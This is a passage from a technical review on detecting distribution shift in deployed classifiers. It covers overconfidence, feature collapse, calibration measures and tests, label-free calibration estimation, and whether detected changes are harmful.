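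The standard version of the detector also counts only shortfalls in coverage at each threshold, so if the hard inputs disappear, coverage rises and V stays at or near zero. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give a second version with upper bounds, which counts excess coverage, and a third that adds the two scores. They left both out of the main experiments because none of their shifts made the networks more confident.

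### Confident predictions far from the training data

Uncertainty monitors work only if unfamiliar inputs change the network's uncertainty. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move far enough from the training data. The result applies to networks built from linear operations, standard pooling and the ReLU activation function, max(0, t).

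Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the class scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. As a scaling factor α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each class score changes linearly with α. The gap between the highest score and the next one therefore grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same row in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition, and it covers almost every direction x.

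If the scores of two classes differ by 2 at α = 1, the confidence is 0.88. Ignoring the constants, the difference grows to 4 at α = 2, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and to 10 at α = 5, which gives 0.99995. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way to correct overconfidence, only raises the α needed to reach a given confidence.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so an image cannot be multiplied indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on images of random noise, increasing the multiplier α until the network was 99.9% confident. For networks trained on four standard image datasets, the median α was between 1.5 and 28. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

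More ordinary unfamiliar images had a weaker effect. The table shows the mean confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and the AUROC for telling each set from CIFAR-10 by confidence alone:

| Images | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | – |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
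| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A confidence of 0.74 in an animal or vehicle is far too high for a photograph of a classroom, and it would mislead anyone who relied on a single prediction. A population monitor could still detect the shift easily, because the mean confidence is far below 0.95. An alarm that responds only to low confidence would miss the altered noise, which makes the network more confident than real photographs do. A two-sided monitor would easily detect a window of such images, because an AUROC of 0.04 is as far from chance as 0.96. Overconfidence hides a shift from a population monitor only when confidence has much the same distribution on the new inputs as on the old ones.

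Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on nearby images chosen to make the network most confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered mean confidence on noise altered to raise confidence from 1.00 to 0.11, with no loss of accuracy. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.76. Deployed networks usually receive new inputs that look more like CIFAR-100 images than noise, so this training may do little for monitoring.

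An ensemble offers partial protection. The theorem is about one network, and different members may become confident in different classes. Their average prediction then stays uncertain, and their disagreement is high. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the members will differ.

### Different inputs with the same representation

Predictive uncertainty fails more completely when a network gives new inputs the same representations as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. A network trained to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones might use only color, because color is enough for the training data. A red apple would then have the same representation as a ripe tomato and get the same confident prediction. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty (2021)* attributes feature collapse to this kind of shortcut and concludes that it makes detecting new inputs from high-level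 representations impossible.

If the new representations have the same distribution as the old ones, no monitor that uses only those representations can detect the change, whether it uses confidence, entropy, coverage or MMD. A test on unlabeled inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift for the same reason. Sampling only the last layer does not help, because every sampled version of that layer receives the same representations. A test on the raw images or on an earlier layer may still detect the change.

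Some methods measure uncertainty by how far an input's representation is from those of the training data, and they depend heavily on avoiding feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty (2021)* examines a method that places a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of a network. The paper finds that the usual training objective directly encourages feature collapse. Ordinary classifiers tend toward a related problem called neural collapse, in which all inputs of one class end up with nearly the same representation. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks (2025)* links neural collapse to feature collapse and uses measures of neural collapse to judge whether a network's representations are suitable for estimating uncertainty.

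The usual remedy is to train the network under a constraint that gives noticeably different inputs noticeably different representations. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (2021)* tests this by measuring how densely the training representations surround each new one. The densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without the constraint but not with it. Inputs that collapse to the same representation must have the same density, so the lack of overlap shows that familiar and unfamiliar inputs did not collapse together among those tested. Overlap alone does not prove collapse, because two different representations can have the same density.

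Complete collapse is probably rare for the shifts that networks encounter in deployment. In Almansour and Tonguz's tests on aerial images, top-class confidence and a score based on distance between representations both distinguished individual images in one dataset from those in the other clearly better than chance.

### Object detectors under shift

Müller and colleagues measured how entropy responds when accuracy falls a long way. They tested three object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image, on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and on six shifted collections of the same kinds of object. These ranged from photographs taken in bad weather to sketches and tattoos. Accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects, placing them correctly and labeling them correctly. The table gives the results with stochastic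 depth:

| Detector | Accuracy: COCO / weather / tattoos | Entropy: COCO / weather / tattoos | Rise in entropy from COCO to tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.266 / 0.161 / 0.054 | 0.646 / 0.944 / 1.375 | 113% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.491 / 0.407 / 0.148 | 0.0091 / 0.0099 / 0.0110 | 21% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.437 / 0.380 / 0.135 | 0.0916 / 0.0939 / 0.1218 | 33% |

Entropy rose on every shifted collection for every detector, but by very different amounts. On tattoos, all three detectors lost between 69% and 80% of their accuracy, but entropy more than doubled for Faster R-CNN and rose by only a fifth for YOLOv8x. Results with Monte Carlo dropout were almost the same, so the sampling method mattered much less than the detector.

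Müller and colleagues take the small rises in entropy as a sign that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident. That may be right, but the measure of entropy differs between detectors. For Faster R-CNN, it is the ordinary entropy (in bits) of a single probability distribution over the classes. The other two give each class a separate yes-or-no probability, and their figure is the average entropy over all the classes, most of which clearly do not apply to any given object. The contrast with Faster R-CNN therefore reflects the measure as well as the network. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx share a measure, but their entropies still differ about tenfold on ordinary photographs, so an alarm threshold chosen for one detector would be useless for another.

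The average entropy also covers only the objects that a detector reports with confidence above a cutoff, so it leaves out any that the detector misses. A detector that started missing half the pedestrians in its images could show no rise in entropy, so a monitor for object detection should also track the number of objects detected per image.

A small rise in entropy may still be detectable. In bad weather, RT-DETRx's entropy rose by only 2.5%, while its accuracy fell by 13%. Whether a monitor would detect that rise depends on how much entropy varies from image to image, which the averages do not show. For example, if the standard deviation of an image's mean entropy were 0.02, a rise of 0.0023 would equal 2.5 standard errors in a window of about 470 images.

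A larger rise in entropy does not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. RT-DETRx was more accurate on handmade objects than on sketches (0.263 against 0.200), yet its entropy was higher on the handmade objects (0.114 against 0.104). Faster R-CNN showed the same reversal. An engineer who used entropy to prioritize these two shifts would therefore address the less harmful one first.

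## What calibration reveals and why it needs labels

Entropy measures how uncertain a network's predictions are, but not whether that uncertainty is justified. Checking this means comparing the network's confidence with how often it is right, which requires labels for recent inputs. With those labels, a calibration monitor can detect shifts that leave the inputs and predictions unchanged.

### Calibration, accuracy and uncertainty

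A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c.

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a classifier is from this. It sorts n labeled predictions into bins by confidence, commonly 15 of them, and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. In the reference window of the hypothetical classifier, easy inputs have confidence and accuracy of 0.95 and hard inputs have 0.60 for both, so ECE is zero.

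A calibrated model can still be useless. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the grade of a tumor. If the model gives every patient the same probabilities, equal to the overall proportions of the grades, it is calibrated but highly inaccurate. If the hypothetical classifier gave every prediction a confidence of 0.88, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would still be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate easy inputs from hard ones.

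The Brier score penalizes this loss of information. For one input, it is

Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely confident mistake, and the score of a window is the average over its inputs. With two classes, a group of inputs with confidence c and accuracy a has an average score of

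2a(1−a) + 2(a−c)².

The first term reflects how often the classifier is wrong, and the second is zero if the group's confidence matches its accuracy. The reference window scores 0.17, and giving every input a confidence of 0.88 raises this to 0.21. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score as a primary measure and ECE only as a secondary one, so that a constant prediction cannot score well just by matching the average accuracy.

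ECE also ignores every class except the one predicted as most likely. Widmann and colleagues compare the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for four tumor grades. Both assign 0.5 to the lowest grade, but the second gives twice the combined probability to the two most serious grades. A stricter definition, strong calibration, requires all the probabilities to match the observed frequencies.

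### Three shifts in the hypothetical classifier

Three shifts show how calibration can differ from accuracy and entropy:

| Recent window | Accuracy | Mean entropy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 20% easy and 80% hard inputs | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Concept shift on easy inputs | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Easy inputs from the second scanner only | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

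In the first shift, only the mix of easy and hard inputs changes. Accuracy and mean confidence both fall by 21 percentage points, so the classifier stays calibrated. A monitor based on ECE would miss this shift, but an entropy monitor detects it from about 25 inputs.

In the second shift, the labels of some easy inputs change, and accuracy on easy inputs falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The classifier still gives them a confidence of 0.95, so ECE is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The inputs and predictions have not changed, so no monitor without labels can detect this shift. Accuracy is higher than after the first shift, but the Brier score is worse because the classifier makes many of the new mistakes with high confidence.

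For the third shift, suppose the easy inputs in the reference window come equally from two scanners. The classifier gives all of them a confidence of 0.95, but it is right on every image from the first scanner and on 90% of those from the second. Its average accuracy on easy inputs is 0.95, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then retires the first scanner, accuracy on easy inputs falls to 0.90 and ECE rises to 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The output probabilities do not change, so neither does entropy. A test on the raw images could detect the change of scanner, but could not show that it had affected accuracy.

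If the hospital retired the second scanner instead, accuracy would rise to 0.92 and ECE would again be 0.04. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, distinguishes the two cases because it is +0.04 when the classifier is overconfident and −0.04 when it is underconfident.

The third shift is a covariate shift, since each image still has the same relation to its label. To see why it breaks calibration, let a(x) be the probability that the prediction for input x is correct. Calibration requires only that, for each confidence level c, a(x) averages c over the inputs with that confidence. Covariate shift does not change a(x), but it can change how often each of those inputs appears, and so change the average. If the confidence equaled a(x) for every input, no covariate shift could break calibration. Engineers can usually check only averages, so a good ECE on the reference window does not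 guarantee a good one after a covariate shift.

### Real networks under shift

#### Corrupted images and temperature scaling

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the classic experiment on calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They also tested text models and models that predict ad clicks.

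One of the methods they compared was temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's class scores by a number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on labeled data like the training data. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a score difference of 2.94, and T = 2 halves this difference and lowers the confidence to 0.81. The predicted class stays the same. Ovadia and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set:

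| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on uncorrupted images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. One would expect this from a method that fits a single number to the average of the reference data. It was still better than no correction on images, but on the advertising data, where the shift replaced some categorical inputs with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

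Ensembles were the most robust method on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, however, the ensembles' median ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's.

#### Newer networks can become better calibrated as they get worse

The networks of 2019 were typically overconfident, and shift made them more so. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image networks with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classifies 86.2% of these photographs correctly, but its ECE is 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate vision transformer.

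On ImageNetV2, all the networks became less accurate, but ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident network worse calibrated and an underconfident one better calibrated. For example, if a network's confidence stays at 0.80 while its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.82, its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A monitor that raises an alarm only when ECE rises would miss this shift. The signed gap would change from −0.10 to −0.02, so it is better to monitor that gap for changes in either direction.

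Correcting the underconfidence in advance can make calibration worse under shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 under the strongest artificial corruption. Underconfidence offsets some of the effect of a shift, and raising the network's confidence removes that offset.

This pattern may not hold for networks trained on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suggest the earlier result came from pretraining on huge numbers of images similar to the test images.

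#### Natural shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent the shifts that occur in deployment. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including new hospitals, countries and staining methods. In one task, the models learned to estimate breast density from one scanner's mammograms and were tested on images from other scanners or of a different type.

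Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. A vision transformer trained from scratch did not match a pretrained one of the same size, so the benefit came from pretraining rather than size. Combining three models in an ensemble also improved calibration, with or without a shift, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated.

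In ensembles, temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than scaling the averaged prediction, but worse calibration on familiar data. In single models, adding photographs of unrelated textures to the data used to choose T, at about 10% of its size, similarly improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar images. The method treats every class as equally likely for a texture photograph, which probably raises T and so lowers confidence on everything. This helps when a shift would make the model overconfident, but it is unnecessary on familiar data. In ensembles, whose averaged predictions are already less confident, the added photographs often worsened calibration even under shift.

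Changing the training objective also helped. Without any later correction, models trained with two penalties on overconfidence (label smoothing and entropy regularization) had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks with new subpopulations of familiar classes, their ECE was half that of normally trained models.

#### Frozen encoders

It is common to leave a pretrained network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its representations, which takes less compute than training the whole network. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained encoders this way on satellite and aerial images, with artificial clouds, sensor noise and blur at five levels. On clean images, average ECE was almost the same for encoders pretrained on images of the Earth (0.034) and those pretrained on ordinary photographs (0.038). Under the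 heaviest cloud, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders, and average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15.

The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under shift. Lehmann and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between the rankings on clean images and under medium cloud. Choosing the network with the lowest validation ECE therefore does not replace measuring calibration on recent data.

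Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the loss of calibration. Each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so all the members received the same representations, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the results for natural shifts. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

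The encoders pretrained on images of the Earth became more overconfident than the others. Their representations changed less when the images were cloudy, and their confidence was almost unrelated to how far an image's representation had moved (a correlation of −0.07, compared with −0.17 for the encoders pretrained on photographs). They also made more than twice as many confident mistakes on images whose representations had moved unusually far. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that confidence can fail as a warning in the networks that become most overconfident.

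### Measuring calibration with few labels

ECE is an average of absolute gaps, so chance makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose a recent window of the hypothetical classifier contains 160 labeled easy inputs and 40 labeled hard ones, and nothing has changed. Observed accuracy will typically differ from 0.95 by about 0.014 on easy inputs and from 0.60 by about 0.06 on hard ones. The average ECE is then 0.80 × 0.014 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.023, although the true value is zero. With 50 labels instead of 200, the average is about 0.045, which is larger than the true ECE of 0.04 after the move to the second scanner.

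More bins make this worse, because each bin has fewer labels. If 15 equally filled bins shared 200 labels, and confidence and accuracy were both about 0.88 in each bin, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a million samples of 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real network on CIFAR-10. The standard estimate with 15 bins was systematically far too high. They found that this bias is worst when the model is perfectly calibrated, which is a problem for a monitor whose reference window comes from a well-calibrated model.

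Bins that are too wide can hide errors. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.96, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.94, the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The gap for the bin is zero, although confidence is 0.05 too low in the first half and 0.05 too high in the second.

The placement of the bins matters too. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with nine predictions, where going from five equal-width bins to ten leaves five bins empty and two with only one prediction each. The problem is worse for modern networks because most of their confidences are close to 1 and fall into the last few bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also recommend two refinements. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts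 it, which works better for calibrated models. The other uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, which works better for miscalibrated models.

For monitoring, detecting a change in calibration matters more than measuring its exact value. Engineers can therefore set the alarm threshold from labeled reference batches that have the same size and bins as the recent window. The bias then affects both sides of the comparison, but it still adds noise, so small shifts remain hard to detect.

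Engineers who know which predictions matter most can test those directly. Suppose they label 20 easy inputs and raise an alarm at four or more mistakes. At an accuracy of 0.95, the false-alarm rate is 1.6%. The test has 77% power against the concept shift, which lowers accuracy to 0.75, but only 13% against the move to the second scanner. With 200 labeled easy inputs and an alarm at 16 or more mistakes, the false-alarm rate is 4.4% and the power against the scanner shift is 86%. Detecting a subtle calibration failure therefore takes hundreds of labels, rather than the few needed for a large one.

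The labels also need to cover the right inputs. If a hospital has experts label only the cases on which the network is uncertain, it will miss a concept shift that affects only confident predictions. Early labels in breast screening, which come only from recalled women, leave a similar gap. Labeling a random sample of all recent inputs avoids this problem, though not the delay before some labels become available. (Checking calibration again each time labels arrive also increases the chance of a false alarm, which methods such as PITMonitor are designed to control.)

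### Kernel calibration tests

Widmann and colleagues avoid bins altogether by adapting the idea behind MMD. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities for an input, and y the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model is strongly calibrated, the error y − p averages zero among inputs with the same prediction. The kernel calibration error looks for a function f of the prediction that is most strongly related to the error:

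KCE = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of E[(y − p)·f(p)].

As with MMD, the size limit comes from a kernel, and the square has a simpler form that uses only pairs of inputs:

KCE² = E[k(p,p′) (y − p)·(y′ − p′)],

where p′ and y′ belong to a second, independent input. (This is the version for an ordinary kernel; Widmann and colleagues also allow kernels that return a matrix.) The formula checks whether similar predictions have errors in the same direction. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the model is strongly calibrated.

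Two inputs with the same prediction, (0.95, 0.05), have a similarity of 1. If both predictions are correct, the product of their errors is 0.005. If one is correct and the other is wrong, the product is −0.095, and if both are wrong, it is 1.805. When 95% of such predictions are correct, the product averages zero. When only 75% are correct, it averages 0.08.

The estimate averages this product over all pairs of labeled inputs. It is unbiased, so its expected value is zero for a calibrated model, however few labels there are. A faster version uses each input in only one pair, as the fast version of MMD does.

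Widmann and colleagues tested the method on three models, using 10,000 artificial datasets for each. Every dataset had 250 labeled predictions over ten classes. The first model was calibrated. For the second, half the labels were drawn from the predicted probabilities and the other half were always the first class. For the third, the labels were random and unrelated to the predictions. The kernel test that uses all pairs, with a threshold estimated by resampling, had about the intended false-alarm rate on the calibrated model and high power against the other two. A test based on ECE rejected the calibrated model too often. Thresholds that hold for every possible distribution gave the kernel tests very little power, as they do for MMD.

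*Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends the approach to any model that predicts probabilities, including models that predict numbers instead of classes, and develops faster estimates.

All these tests check whether a model is exactly calibrated, and few real networks are. With enough labels, the test would reject the hypothesis that ConvNeXt is calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, even without any shift. The kernel estimate is therefore more useful for monitoring when engineers compare its recent value with its values on reference batches, as they would for ECE. Unlike with ECE, chance does not raise the kernel estimate on average.

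### Estimating calibration without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to estimate calibration or accuracy from unlabeled recent inputs and labeled reference data. No such method can detect a pure concept shift, so each one has to assume something about how labels relate to inputs after the shift.

#### Assuming covariate shift

Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. It weights each labeled reference input by the frequency of such inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the reference data, then computes accuracy or ECE on the weighted data. In the scanner example, images from the second scanner rise from half of the easy inputs to all of them, so they get a weight of 2 and images from the first scanner get a weight of 0. The weighted accuracy on easy inputs is 0.90, which gives the correct ECE of 0.04 without any new labels.

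This works only if the weights reflect the scanner, for example because the image header records it. Weights based on the network's confidence would all be 1, since the confidences have not changed, and the estimated ECE would stay at zero. The reference data must also include the new kind of input, so weighting could not help with a third scanner. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states two conditions for weighting: the relation between labels and inputs must be unchanged, and the reference data must have sufficient coverage. It adds that the failure of one weighting method does not prove that this relation has changed.

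*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimates without labels have mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It addresses cases in which a population change and data quality problems occur at the same time.

A related approach tries to correct the predictions themselves. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) compares several corrections for covariate shift. In one test, a small classifier trained on other digit images was applied to MNIST. Its average calibration error per class was 5.41% with no correction and 5.18% with temperature scaling. The paper's own method, which needs no labels from the new data, reduced the error to 1.66%, which is still about ten times the 0.16% that an ideal correction reached.

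#### Assuming label shift

If only the class frequencies have changed, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) instead weights each labeled reference input by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. In the earlier example, where the cancer rate doubles from 1% to 2%, each reference woman with cancer gets a weight of 2 and each healthy woman a weight of 0.99. For women with the suspicious appearance, the weighted data reproduce the rise in the chance of cancer from 17% to 29%, so a network that still predicts 17% for them is 12 percentage points too low.

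The new class frequencies are unknown without labels, so the method estimates them from the network's predictions. It can use the confusion matrix, as in black-box shift detection, or find the frequencies that make the predictions most likely. The second approach requires a well-calibrated network, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough.

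Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimate on image networks with 20 to 152 layers, using data in which some classes were much rarer than others before or after the shift. They report that the estimates were reliable throughout and better when they supplied the true class frequencies. The method also assumes that no new classes appear and that each class looks the same as before, and a new scanner would violate the second assumption.

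When inputs and class frequencies both change, neither kind of weighting is enough. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) handles a limited version of this case, in which only the labels and a few features shift.

#### Assuming that confidence remains reliable

Some methods estimate accuracy directly from the network's outputs. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes several, including one that estimates the fall in accuracy as the fall in mean confidence. This estimate is exact when only the mix of easy and hard inputs changes. But if the network was calibrated on the reference window, the estimated accuracy always equals the mean confidence. The method therefore cannot be used to check calibration, because it assumes the network is still calibrated after the shift. Methods based on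 the agreement between several networks avoid that assumption, but they assume instead that agreement still tracks accuracy.

Recalibration without labels has the same weakness. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives a correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and states that the correction is only as reliable as the label-free accuracy estimate it uses.

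*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an example in which the usual corrections failed. It trained a small classifier on the representations of a video-language model to predict whether the model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an external benchmark. It was right on 14% of the external cases with the original decision threshold and on 87% with a threshold chosen using labels from the benchmark. Temperature scaling could not improve accuracy at the original threshold. Estimating the new class frequencies did not help either, because the estimate depended on how many cases passed that same threshold. The representations still contained most of the information needed for a correct answer, but finding the right threshold required labels.

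## Detectable, task-relevant and harmful change

An alarm can support three claims of very different importance. One is that the data have changed: recent inputs, or the network's representations of them, follow a different distribution from the reference data. Another is that the change reaches the outputs, so that the predictions follow a different distribution too. The most important is that the change does harm, which means that a stated performance measure has worsened by more than a stated tolerance. Engineers who have some recent labels can test for harm directly, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does by tracking how far the expected loss has risen above its reference level. Without labels, they have to infer harm from the inputs and outputs, and the hypothetical classifier shows how unreliable that can be:

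| Change | Input distribution | Output distribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner adds a faint border that affects no prediction | Changes | Same | Stays at 0.88 |
| Hard inputs disappear | Changes | Changes | Rises to 0.95 |
| The share of hard inputs rises from 20% to 80% | Changes | Changes | Falls to 0.67 |
| The hospital retires the first scanner | Changes | Same | Falls to 0.84 |
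| Concept shift on easy inputs | Same | Same | Falls to 0.72 |

The only general rule is that a change in the outputs implies a change in the inputs. Neither change is necessary or sufficient for harm. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the performance measure. For example, a larger share of hard inputs lowers accuracy but leaves ECE at zero.

### A change that cannot reach the outputs

In Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, the first row of this table becomes an exact experiment on chest radiographs. The last layer of a classifier usually computes its class scores, or logits, as

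z = Wh + b,

where h is the representation, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, moving the representation along v leaves every logit unchanged. These directions make up the null space of W. With 1,024 activations and five logits, the null space has at least 1,019 dimensions, so nearly all the directions in which a representation can move have no effect on the predictions.

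To turn any direction v into one of these, Badea and colleagues subtract the part of it that affects the logits:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the rows of W are independent. Suppose a network has two activations and one logit, equal to their sum, so W = (1, 1). For v = (1, 0), the part to subtract is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves v_null = (0.5, −0.5). Moving along v_null raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum stays the same.

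Badea and colleagues applied this to two public DenseNet-121 networks trained on different data. Both estimate the probabilities of findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each network, the team found the direction in which the reference representations varied most, projected it into the null space and added a multiple of the result to the representations of 2,000 images. They used three step sizes per network, making six interventions. The largest step equalled the median distance of a representation from the mean.

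Two MMD tests, both with random Fourier features, each compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered ones. One test used 64 principal components of the representation, and the other used the logits for five findings. The representation test raised an alarm for all six interventions, and the logit test raised none. The projection preserved all 18 of each network's outputs. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the Brier score changed by less than 10⁻¹⁰, both of which are rounding errors.

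The experiment shows that a harmless change can look like a serious one. The six interventions produced MMD values between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those from 30 ordinary alterations to the images, so an engineer who judged shifts by the size of the MMD would have ranked some of the interventions among the worst. The experiment does not show how often real shifts are harmless, because the algebra guarantees that the logit monitor will not detect these interventions.

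The representation monitor also missed changes the team made to the representations in a direction outside the 64 principal components, raising no alarm in six tests.

A second experiment moved the representations by the smallest amount that would add a chosen constant to all five logits. The representation monitor detected five of these six changes, and the logit monitor detected three. The intervention was harmful as measured by the Brier score, which worsened by up to 0.00135, but not as measured by AUROC, which did not change. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the images, and adding the same amount to every image's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

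### Thirty ordinary image changes

Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a dark patch in the center, each at three strengths. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of alteration and network, and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of windows.

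The direction in which the representations moved may partly explain this gap. For a typical alteration, about 13% of the squared movement was in the five dimensions that affect the logits. Movement in a random direction would put only 0.5% there, so the alterations affected the outputs far more than random movement would. But the other 87%, which a representation monitor could also detect, had no effect on the predictions.

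The outputs may have changed in more than 52% of cases. A test on 200 images can miss a small change, and the five logits varied almost entirely together, so they provided little more than one dimension of variation to test. The high alarm rate for representations does not indicate widespread harm, since ECE improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

#### Which signals predicted which harm

The team then tested whether the size of a signal could predict the amount of harm. For each signal, they fitted a line to nine kinds of alteration on one network and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind on the other network. The table gives the average error of these predictions, divided by the error from guessing the average harm of the nine kinds. A value below 1 means the signal predicted harm better than that guess did.

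| Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean representation | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on representations | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Shift in mean logits | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Shift in mean probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in mean pixels | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

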